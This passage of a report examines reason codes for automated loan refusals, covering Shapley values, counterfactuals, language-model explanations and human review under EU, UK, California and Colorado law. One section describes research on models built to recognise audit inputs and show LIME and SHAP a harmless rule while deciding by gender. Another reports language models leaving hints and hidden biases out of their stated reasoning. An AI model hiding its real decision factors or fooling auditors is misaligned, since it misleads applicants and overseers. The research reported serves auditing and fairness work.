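| Utilisation | 638 | 604 | −34 | 1/6 |
| Enquiries | 645 | 611 | −34 | 1/6 |
| Both | 630 | 596 | −34 | 1/3 |

The change is always −34, so the Shapley value is −34, the same as the distance from the average. The two are equal in any additive model, where each factor contributes separately. The values for the three factors (−34, −15 and −8) add up to −57, the gap between 596 and 653.

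The formula does not determine which reference the lender should use. With the maximum as the reference, it gives −60 for utilisation, −44 for history and −10 for enquiries, so utilisation is again the main reason. The best reference depends on the purpose. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each job candidate with the group that has the higher success rate, because an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether a member of that group would have got a different result.

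### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation starts from the cut-off. The lender's software searches for the record closest to the applicant's that would have passed:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 620 and x′ being feasible

The applicant's record is *x* and the altered record is *x′*. The feasibility condition excludes changes nobody could make, such as gaining two more years of credit history within a week.

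The applicant needs 24 more points. He can get them by repaying $1,200 now, or by waiting 14 months without applying for credit elsewhere, which adds 14 points for history and 10 when the old enquiries drop out. He can also wait a year for 22 points and repay $100 to gain the other two. Removing the enquiries alone would not be enough, since it adds only 10 points.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the lender compares dollars with months, and the lender can't work out the right comparison for a particular person from credit data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan make this point in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). They also warn that a change can affect other parts of someone's life, as when the applicant spends his rent money on his card debt, and that the lender may replace its model before he finishes. If the lender raises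 its cut-off to 630 next spring, it will refuse him even though he followed advice that was accurate when he received it.

Real scorecards usually award points in bands, so small changes can also have odd effects. In a scorecard printed in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), someone who cuts their use of revolving credit from 60% to 59% gains ten points, then no more until it falls to about 26%.

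A US refusal notice must by law give the principal reasons, so a counterfactual cannot replace them. Barocas and colleagues note that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reasons" well. A notice that mentioned only the $1,200 would leave out the applicant's short history, the factor on which he is furthest behind other people. The lender should give both the reasons and the counterfactual, since the counterfactual adds one sentence to the notice and the applicant can act on it.

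### When factors interact

In many newer models, the effect of one factor depends on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 units to an applicant's estimated risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

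In half of the orderings, history switches before utilisation and adds nothing, and utilisation then adds 4. In the other half the roles are reversed, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. A notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet improving either history or utilisation would lower the risk by 4, more than fixing either of the problems named in the notice. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

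The lender could instead rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone. But some models apply a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute the penalty to neither.

Interactions can also make a reason code mean the opposite of what people expect. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, built a simulation in which, among heavy users of credit, those with short histories were less risky. One refused applicant had an account more than 24 years old, and its age was the second-largest contributor to the refusal. If the notice gave the reason only as "length of credit history", this applicant would probably assume that the lender wanted an even longer one.

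Some lenders prevent such surprises by building constraints into the model, for instance that higher utilisation can never improve a score. Nair and colleagues demonstrated their method on a neural network with constraints like this.

### When factors overlap

Shapley calculations use artificial records that combine one person's values with another's. If the inputs are related, some of these records are impossible, such as a $4,000 balance on a $1,000 limit with 10% utilisation. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

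The software can avoid impossible records by filling each gap only with values that occur among people whose other details match. But a factor can then be given weight because it is related to one that the model uses. If a model uses income and ignores postcodes, for example, postcodes may still get a Shapley value above zero because they predict income. A lender that named them as a reason would break the federal rule that reasons must be factors it scored. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which credit data never are.

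Overlapping inputs can also push an important reason off the list. Suppose a late payment lowers someone's score by 20 points, split equally between "accounts 30 days late" and "accounts 60 days late". Enquiries, which lower it by 12 points, would rank above both. Lenders deal with this by grouping related inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as one block, which also prevents impossible combinations of the three. But the block's value does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, so the lender still has to work out which to put in the notice.

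### How often the methods disagree

Sudjianto and Burakov also found that the choice of comparison group changed the leading reason more often than errors in the model did. In each of five simulations, they calculated Shapley values for 400 refused applicants against two sets of 50 people who had only just passed. One set was random, and the other contained the people whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two sets for 32% of applicants. When they kept the random set and replaced the model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for about 7%.

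In the most extreme case, an applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and used 53% of his credit limit. People in the random set also used 53% on average, so late payment was easily the main reason. Everyone in the similar set had paid late too, but they used only 27% of their credit, so heavy borrowing became the main reason. The random set seems closer to the federal commentary, which refers to the average of people who barely passed and doesn't mention similarity. Shanklin and colleagues also favour comparing applicants with people near the cut-off, but don't choose between the two sets.

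*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the broader problem that explanation methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then ran six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Krishna and colleagues also found that data scientists often settled such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

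*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes the disagreement mostly to differences in what the methods measure, and much less to differences in their quality. The scorecard example supports this view, since both of its notices were correct. A lender therefore can't solve the problem by buying better software, and has to decide what its notices are supposed to tell people.

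Testing the explanations doesn't settle how far to trust them either, because the tests can disagree. One common test removes the named factors and checks whether the score changes a lot. Another keeps only the named factors and checks whether the score stays about the same. Suppose a model applies the same penalty whether one or both of two factors are bad. If both are bad and the notice names only one, the notice passes the second test, because that factor alone triggers the penalty. It fails the first, because the other factor still triggers the penalty when the named one is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

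### Hiding the real reason

Some explanation software tests a model on artificial records, which a dishonest company can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues attacked two popular tools. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the results for slightly altered versions of a person's record. In one experiment on German credit data, they built a model that decided real cases by gender alone. A second component recognised artificial records and switched to a harmless rule based on loan payments as a share of income. The tools mostly tested the harmless rule, so their explanations could make a sexist model look acceptable.

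Counterfactual explanations can be manipulated in a similar way. In 2021 Slack and colleagues trained models that appeared to offer different groups equally easy ways to get approved. But a tiny change to the records of people in a favoured group produced recommendations that were up to 20 times easier to follow. An auditor who tested only the unaltered records would have missed this disparity.

These were laboratory demonstrations and don't show that any lender has done this. A lender that wants to avoid an embarrassing reason could more easily try several comparison groups and keep the one it likes, without falsifying anything. The best protection is to make the lender choose its method and comparison group before it sees the cases, record both in the system's documentation and use them for everyone. An auditor can then recalculate the reasons for a sample of refusals.

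### What applicants can do with an explanation

People are fairly good at finding wrong facts about themselves. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their files from the three national credit bureaus with a trained helper. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and about one in five got a bureau to correct something. For one person in 20, the score changed by more than 25 points, which would be enough to get the applicant who scored 596 his loan. But these people had help and saw their whole file, which is much more than someone who receives four reason codes sees.

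Judging whether a model is sound is harder. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction from two or eight factors, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely and were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected information overload. A loan applicant may have less trouble with this, because he knows far more about his own finances than the participants knew about the apartments.

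Other studies measure whether explanations seem fair. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an imaginary loan decision, with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. People who got an explanation rated the information they received as fairer, and those who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer. These ratings don't show whether anyone could have found an error. Few studies follow real applicants from an explanation to a corrected decision, so the practical value of most explanation methods to the people who receive them is still largely unknown.

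### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid many of these problems by choosing an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to see how it reaches each result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. She reasoned that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

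In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), an interpretable model was slightly more accurate than a much less readable one, contrary to the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared models on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients, measuring how often each model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. An additive model with a few interactions between pairs of factors scored 0.858. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, scored 0.846. Ordinary logistic regression, the traditional basis for scorecards, scored 0.843.

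The additive model also gave asthma patients a lower risk of death, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and they had done well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. Doctors could see this pattern in the model and remove it. The random forest could have learned the same pattern from the same data, but it would have been hard to find.

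In a broader comparison, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data arranged in tables, which is how lenders store most of their data.

The evidence is less favourable to traditional scorecards. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several complex ones predicted default better than logistic regression. That is a good reason to replace an old scorecard, but a modern additive model may provide most of the improvement. A lender should have to show that a black box beats the best readable model on the lender's own data before accepting the extra difficulty of explaining it. Even with a readable model, the lender will have to choose a reference for its reason codes, and an additive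 model with 300 inputs is not readable in practice.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any decision. Researchers call a reason faithful if it matches what actually determined the answer, and they test this by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor preferred a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

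Another 2025 study, by Arcuschin and colleagues, used a different test and found far fewer problems. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. GPT-4o mini justified contradictory answers in 13% of cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. A model can evidently be consistent on factual questions and still leave out an influence on its answer, and omissions matter more for a refusal notice.

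In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions much closer to a lender's. They gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, along with hiring and university admissions cases. Other models suggested factors that might influence the decisions and, for each one, wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. The researchers looked for factors that shifted approvals in one direction but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

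Every model had at least one such hidden influence. In loan decisions, five of the seven approved women more often than otherwise identical men, by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two models favored applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. For one pair of applications with the same finances, the model gave justifications that would each have looked reasonable alone. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

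These effects are small for each applicant but can add up. If half of the invented lender's 100,000 applicants are women, an advantage of two percentage points would mean about 1,000 more approvals a year than if the model treated them as men.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and wrongly flagged none of the open ones as secret. However, the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended factor, even after the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors for this reason. The method can also detect only influences that a person or model has proposed for testing. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to help, since one such model left out about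 as much as a similar model without that training.

### What the lender should do

A lender should not copy a language model's stated reasons into a refusal notice without testing them, because plausible reasons may not be accurate enough for Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex models, but the withdrawal did not change the requirement.

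The lender can test a stated reason by changing details of the application and running the model repeatedly. Suppose a language model recommends refusing an applicant "because of three overdrafts" in 80 of 100 runs. With the overdrafts removed, it still recommends refusal in 76 of 100 runs. With the overdrafts restored and a two-month gap in employment removed, it does so in only 15. The gap was the main reason, even though the model cited the overdrafts. This works for a few disputed cases, but running hundreds of versions of every application would be slow and expensive, and the lender might never think to test the effect of the applicant's writing style.

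It is usually better to use the language model only to read the payslips and bank statements and fill in fields such as monthly income and number of overdrafts, which a scorecard then turns into a score. The lender can then calculate the reasons exactly. The language model may still misread a payslip, but the applicant can check the fields and spot that factual error.

The lender could also have a language model turn the calculated reasons into plain English. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a prompt for this, which lists the three factors with the largest Shapley values and asks for an explanation tailored to the person. The prompt also includes protected characteristics, such as sex or race, that the scoring model did not use. Including them helps researchers study whether explanations differ between groups, but a lender should leave them out and check that the finished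 notice names only the factors it calculated. The lender also should not have the language model work out the counterfactual. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which language models often changed too much of the input, or too little to alter the result. For the applicant with 596 points, the lender can work out the counterfactual from the scorecard by subtraction.

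## How human oversight and review are supposed to work

An applicant who has found a mistake in her file still needs somebody with the power to change the result. Human review gives her access to one on request, whereas human oversight continues as long as the system runs, even if nobody complains.

| Rule | Who acts | When | With what power | Does the decision stand meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
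| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | While the system runs | Disregard or reverse an output; stop the system | Yes, unless an overseer steps in |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Someone at the organisation that took the decision | After a request | Change the decision | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone at the organisation that took the decision | After a request | Change the decision | Yes |
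| Colorado | A reviewer whom the deployer designates | After a request | Approve, modify or override the decision | Suspended "where possible", under the August draft |
| California | A human reviewer, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | After an appeal | Overturn the decision | Yes |

### Oversight while the system runs

From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build the controls into the product or tell the deployer what to set up. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint overseers with the necessary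 competence, training, authority and support.

Suppose the invented lender normally refuses 20% of applicants, but one morning, after a software update, it refuses 45%. An overseer who sees the figure can switch off automatic refusals and send the day's applications to loan officers. If she needs the sales director's permission first, she doesn't have the authority that Article 26 requires.

Neither article requires a person to check every output. In theory, one employee could oversee all 100,000 of the lender's decisions by watching totals, without opening a file. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. The Act requires no such check for lending, so an employee overseeing the system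 may notice a faulty update but will rarely spot a single wrongly recorded debt, which the applicant has to raise herself.

### Review on request in the EU and the UK

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a person can obtain human intervention in a solely automated decision, express their point of view and contest the result. This applies to decisions based on a contract or the person's consent. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for a public benefit, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime.

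The SCHUFA judgment makes this right awkward to use, because the applicant may have to ask the credit agency for human review, and the agency can only change the score. Only the bank can grant the loan, and it could argue that it owes the applicant no review because the agency made the decision. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive largely solves this for the loans it covers, because it also entitles consumers to ask the lender to review the creditworthiness assessment and the decision.

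The UK had the same Article 22 as the EU until February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions with serious effects on almost any lawful ground, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, they must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the outcome. The law used to prohibit most such decisions and now depends much more on people asking for a review afterwards.

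### Review on request in California and Colorado

In California, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must choose between letting people opt out of the automated decision and use another process, and letting them appeal afterwards to a human reviewer who can overturn it. People who distrust the system from the start are protected by the opt-out, but an appeal helps only those who learn that the decision went against them and then challenge it.

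A business doesn't have to offer either if it uses the system only to assess someone's ability to perform when making an admission or hiring decision, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. If the invented lender screens its own job candidates with such a tool, a rejected candidate in California may have no right to reach a person. The business makes the initial judgement about whether its tool works and doesn't discriminate.

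Under Colorado's statute, when an AI system materially influences an adverse outcome, the deployer must offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Schools and universities that follow federal student-privacy law may use their existing complaint and appeal procedures instead. Hospitals are exempt from most of the statute, but if they use AI to decide who gets financial assistance, they must tell patients how to request a review, where one is available.

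### What makes a review meaningful

Colorado's statute has the most detailed test. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An employee who can only recommend a change to her manager does not qualify.

The reviewer must consider the "relevant, available primary evidence", a phrase the statute does not define. For a loan, it presumably means payslips, bank statements and the receipt for a repaid debt, rather than a score or summary derived from them. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and must not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it, but the vendor can keep its source code and model weights secret.

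The ban on defaulting to the output is the hardest requirement to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the system writes "confirmed" whether they spent an hour on the case or didn't think about it at all. The statute does not require it, but the lender could make the difference visible by having reviewers read the evidence and note a provisional view before they see the score.

### What the August draft added

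According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, one aim of the rules is to clarify when a review is "meaningful." The August draft addressed this in considerable detail. Seyfarth concluded that the draft would make human review a staffed, documented process.

Under the draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. This does little to ensure an independent review when software alone refused the loan, because any employee then qualifies, including the manager who chose the cut-off of 620. The lender should pick someone else, since that manager has a reason to defend the cut-off.

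The more serious the outcome, the more the reviewer must know. Management must not steer the result or retaliate against the reviewer. A lender that told reviewers to reverse no more than 2% of refusals would presumably break the rule against steering, even if it never commented on a particular case.

The draft also prohibits using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review, presumably because a second AI system might repeat the first one's mistake or persuade the reviewer to trust it. However, the statute's exclusion for tools that only summarise or organise information also lists translation. If that exclusion extends to loan decisions at all, a reviewer could argue that she may use software to translate a Spanish payslip.

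When requesting a review, the person must be able to say why she wants it, which information she disputes and what further evidence she has. Until she makes the request, the deployer can ignore any new information she sends, even if it refused her because her file was incomplete. The deployer must confirm receipt and explain the process within 10 days, and must finish the review and answer within 45 days of the request. The answer must state the result, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons. Those reasons must address her evidence, so a general account of how the model works is not enough.

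The Colorado Department of Law offered deployers two main types of review, and the reviewer chooses the one that could change the result. If the system may have malfunctioned, the reviewer can have it corrected and repeat the decision. If the system worked as designed but considered the wrong factors, lacked important information or faced an atypical case, the reviewer would probably have to look at the affected person's evidence and judge whether it changes the outcome.

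### The "commercially reasonable" limit

The draft lists seven factors for deciding how much review is commercially reasonable: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, the value of examining the evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers. No single factor is decisive. The deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

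If the outcome severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. The deployer already carries the burden of proof, so the presumption mainly limits its grounds for refusing review. It must show that the review is technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome. The second ground is circular, because often the only way to know whether a review would change the outcome is to do it.

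The Department's example is a tenant whose landlord declines to renew her lease. The system counted rental violations against her even though an investigation had cleared her of them. The software has no way to take the investigation into account, so correcting it would not help, and the reviewer must read her evidence. In a variation, the data show that the tenant had no violations and always paid on time, yet the system still predicts that she won't pay. The reviewer then has to examine the system, and if the landlord cannot fix it, someone must reassess her case from the start.

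The draft's credit example is much less generous to the customer. A shop refuses her its credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was under the threshold and confirms the refusal. The draft says the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires every reviewer to consider the available relevant primary evidence. A reviewer who checks only that the software applied its threshold correctly comes close to defaulting to the output.

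### What the final rules kept

The Department's October draft moved the review provisions from Rule 7 to Rule 8, and Crenshaw still considered that draft more prescriptive than the statute. Staney reports that the rules adopted on 19 November keep the 10-day and 45-day deadlines and the ban on automated help. Staney links to a legal analysis whose title calls the rules a "commercial reasonableness roadmap", so they also keep some guidance on that limit. Deployers should check the adopted text before relying on other details of the August draft, particularly the two types of review and the examples.

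Staney cautions that in early December the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in xAI's lawsuit had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. If the judge had not decided by mid-December, a refused applicant could request a review on 1 January, but the attorney general could not yet penalise a lender that ignored the request.

### A wrong input

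The applicant's file still listed a $1,150 debt that she had paid in January. She requests a review on 15 March 2027 and attaches the receipt. Under the August draft, the lender must confirm the request by 25 March and answer it by 29 April.

The reviewer opens the decision record and finds that the inputs include one unpaid debt reported by the credit bureau. The payment receipt is dated before the decision, so she has the lender correct the data and run the application through version 4.2 of the scoring model again. The score rises from 596 to 646, above the cut-off, and she approves the loan. In her answer, she cites the debt, the receipt and both scores.

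In this case a human adds little beyond accepting the receipt. The draft treats reconsideration on corrected data as a separate right, and software can handle the entire reconsideration if the lender's process is fully automatic. This is faster for the applicant, provided the wrong input was the only problem.

### Accurate inputs and unusual circumstances

Rerunning the model would not help the applicant in the scorecard example, who also scored 596. He was using 60% of his $5,000 credit limit, and the lender's data about him are correct. Suppose a storm damaged his roof, he put $1,500 of repairs on his card, and his insurer has agreed in writing to reimburse him within three weeks. The scorecard has no field for an expected insurance payment, so every rerun gives 596.

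A reviewer who judges the case afresh reads the insurer's letter and checks the repair bill against his card statement. The payment would cut his use of credit to 30% of the limit and raise his score to 626. She could override the refusal, or modify it by approving the loan on condition that he first uses the insurance money to repay the card. Human judgement is most useful for this kind of conditional approval, because the scorecard can only pass or fail him.

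The lender would find it hard to claim that the review is commercially unreasonable. The review takes perhaps an hour, the evidence is short and could plainly change the outcome, and the lender already employs people who can judge it.

But the result depends heavily on what he writes. If he mentions the storm, his circumstances look atypical and the draft directs the reviewer to his evidence. If he writes only "please reconsider", the lender can cite the store-card example, confirm that the score was added up correctly and close the case. In a comment on the October draft, published by Contestability, Thornhill argues that a right to review needs more than an invitation to appeal, because people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and find out what may be wrong with it. The lender could help by asking on the request form whether anything unusual has affected the applicant's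 finances.

### The review record

The August draft requires the deployer to keep a record of each review. The record for the applicant with the damaged roof might look like this.

| Required content | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's identity, authority and training | Senior loan officer 17; may approve loans up to $20,000; completed review training in February |
| Timestamps | Opened 14:05, closed 14:52 |
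| Primary evidence available | Insurer's letter, repair bill, card statement, three payslips |
| Access to the system's use, limits, inputs and main factors | Vendor's manual; decision record with points for each factor |
| Result | Modified |
| Written justification | Insurer will pay $1,500 within three weeks; applicant must use it to repay the card before the loan starts |

With this record, an auditor can find reviews that lasted 40 seconds, or 50 justifications with identical wording. The draft's weakness is that it records which evidence was available to the reviewer, and an officer can have four documents available without opening any of them. Thornhill wanted records of what reviewers considered. Most document systems can log when someone opens a file, so the lender could add these logs at almost no cost, although they would not show whether the officer read the file carefully.

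### The reward for token review

Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules cover only decisions without enough human involvement, so a deployer can avoid them by adding a person to the process. The UK's rules likewise apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

A lender has an incentive to have an officer briefly confirm every refusal instead of properly reviewing the ones applicants challenge, because it can take less staff time. Suppose the lender refuses 20,000 people a year, 1,000 of them request a review, and each review takes an hour, for a total of 1,000 hours. Spending one minute confirming each of the 20,000 refusals would take about 333 hours. The lender could then claim that a human made every decision, and applicants would lose their right to a proper review.

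The 2018 EU guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement, and the officer's minute would surely fail California's test of human involvement. But such failures are hard to detect, because the applicant sees only a letter saying that an employee considered her case. Complying with the EU's AI Act could even weaken her position. If an officer genuinely checks every score as part of human oversight, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and she would lose the right to demand human intervention under that article. Borrowers can fall back on the Consumer Credit Directive, but job candidates have no equivalent.

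Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision reduces this reward. Crenshaw objects that the presumption removes the incentive to involve people at all, but deployers still have a reason to review decisions carefully, because careful review can rebut the presumption. The presumption does remove the incentive for cursory approval, which is a good thing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, an earlier submission, asked for objective signs that a human had stayed meaningfully involved. It suggested authority to review information, to consider additional factors, and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. These are all powers, and the officer with one minute per refusal could have them all. The adopted rules are better in this respect because they also count independent analysis and sufficient time. That is awkward for recruiters, who, as Staney points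 out, bought these tools to get through candidates faster.

### Reversals are a poor measure

The August draft says that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". It offers no comparable sign for a careful review that upholds a correct decision, though it does not say that a confirmation is meaningless. It also does not count a partial change, such as the conditional loan, as a sign of meaningful review.

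Suppose 1,000 people request a review of a lender's refusal, and 100 of the refusals were wrong. A careful reviewer reverses 80 of those errors and confirms every other refusal. A careless reviewer approves every second request without reading it, which corrects about 50 errors but also overturns about 450 sound refusals. The override rate, the share of outputs a reviewer changes, is 8% for the careful reviewer and 50% for the careless one. The draft treats an override as a sign of meaningful review, so by its measure the careless reviewer has conducted 500 meaningful reviews and the careful one only 80.

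The draft's basic definition is better because it depends on whether a review *could* change the outcome. To test that, the lender could give a random sample of confirmed refusals to another reviewer who doesn't know the earlier result. If the two reviewers often disagree, the confirmations are unreliable. A high written standard does not guarantee that reviewers catch errors, and researchers have measured how accurate they are in practice.

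### Cost and volume

Deployers object most strongly to the potential volume of reviews. The employment law firm Ogletree asks whether an employer that rejected hundreds or thousands of applicants could reasonably be expected to reconsider every decision, and whether the answer changes if a CV-sorting tool screened out only 15. It also asks whether an employer may give workers different levels of review depending on whether it used an algorithm to discipline them. The statute creates some of that inequality, because it gives no right to review to workers whose managers decided without AI.

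Crenshaw objects that the Department has added to the statute, and it did add the independent reviewer, the ban on automated help and the deadlines. But the statute requires more than the trained reviewer with authority to override that Crenshaw describes. The reviewer must also consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output and understand its principal factors. The ban on automated help could be expensive if a reviewer has to read two years of bank statements without software that picks out the relevant payments.

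Human review can be feasible at high volume because a deployer has to review only the decisions that people ask it to review. If loan officers used to spend half an hour on each of a hypothetical lender's 100,000 annual applications, automation saved 50,000 hours a year. Reviewing 1,000 refusals for an hour each would use 2% of that time. Even if half of the 20,000 refused applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or a fifth of the time saved. Requests could become more common as people use AI assistants to write them, but the time saved leaves plenty of room for more reviews.

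The calculation is less favourable for employers, because a review may come too late to help. If 2,000 people apply for one job and the employer fills it within a month, a candidate who wins her review on day 45 can no longer get the job. The draft's suspension "where possible" would mean holding the vacancy open for everyone who asked for a review, which few employers could do. In large recruitment rounds, reviewing a sample of rejections before making an offer would be more useful. Colorado does not require this, because its right to review applies only after a rejection and only on request.

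## How often human reviewers catch the system's errors

Reviewers correct some of a system's errors, but they also overturn some decisions that were right. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors and spoil a share *f* of the right answers. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The error rate after review is the share of cases where reviewers miss the system's error plus the share where they introduce one. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers correct 40% of its errors but wrongly change 4% of its correct answers, they miss errors in 3% of cases and introduce them in 3.8%. Reviewing every case therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 6.8%.

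If the same reviewers see only contested decisions, 30% of which are wrong, they cut the error rate to 20.8%. Their skill hasn't changed, but a larger share of the decisions they see are wrong, so they have more errors to correct and fewer correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing on request

Review reduces the number of errors only if the system's error rate is greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. For reviewers who correct 40% of errors and wrongly change 4% of correct decisions, that threshold is 0.04 / 0.44, or about 9%. Checking every decision therefore gets harder to justify as systems become more accurate. If the system erred in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers would raise the error rate to almost 4.6%.

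Suppose the invented lender refuses 20,000 people a year, and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong, meaning the lender would have approved the application had it applied its own rules to the correct facts. Of the 20,000 people refused, 1,000 ask for a review, including 300 of those wrongly refused.

| | No review | Review of all 20,000 refusals | Review of the 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still wrongly refused | 1,000 | 600 | 880 |
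| People wrongly approved by a reviewer | 0 | 760 | 28 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 1,360 | 908 |

Review on request gives the lowest total, but it leaves 280 more people wrongly refused than reviewing everything would. The formula counts every error equally, but the lender may want to weight them differently because a bad loan can cost it thousands of dollars. A benefits agency might accept several small overpayments to avoid cutting off one family's rent money, so reviewing everything could be better for that agency despite the higher total.

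An organisation that reviews every result should worry most about *f*, the share of correct results that reviewers wrongly change. If the system's error rate is 5% and reviewers wrongly change 4% of correct results, they have to catch more than 76% of the errors to lower the error rate at all. If they wrongly change only 1%, catching 40% of the errors cuts the rate to just under 4%. To reduce *f*, the lender could tell reviewers to change a result only if they can point to a document that contradicts it.

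Without waiting for anyone to request a review, it could also select files that are more likely to contain errors, such as those where the payslip and the credit bureau record show different incomes. If more than 9% of those files contain errors, reviewing them should help.

### How few people appeal

US health insurance provides some of the best field data on appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for older and disabled Americans. These plans often require approval before they pay for a treatment. In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

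That amounts to about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. If a quarter of the unappealed refusals were wrong, about 900,000 errors would have gone uncorrected, more than twice the number of successful appeals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by people.

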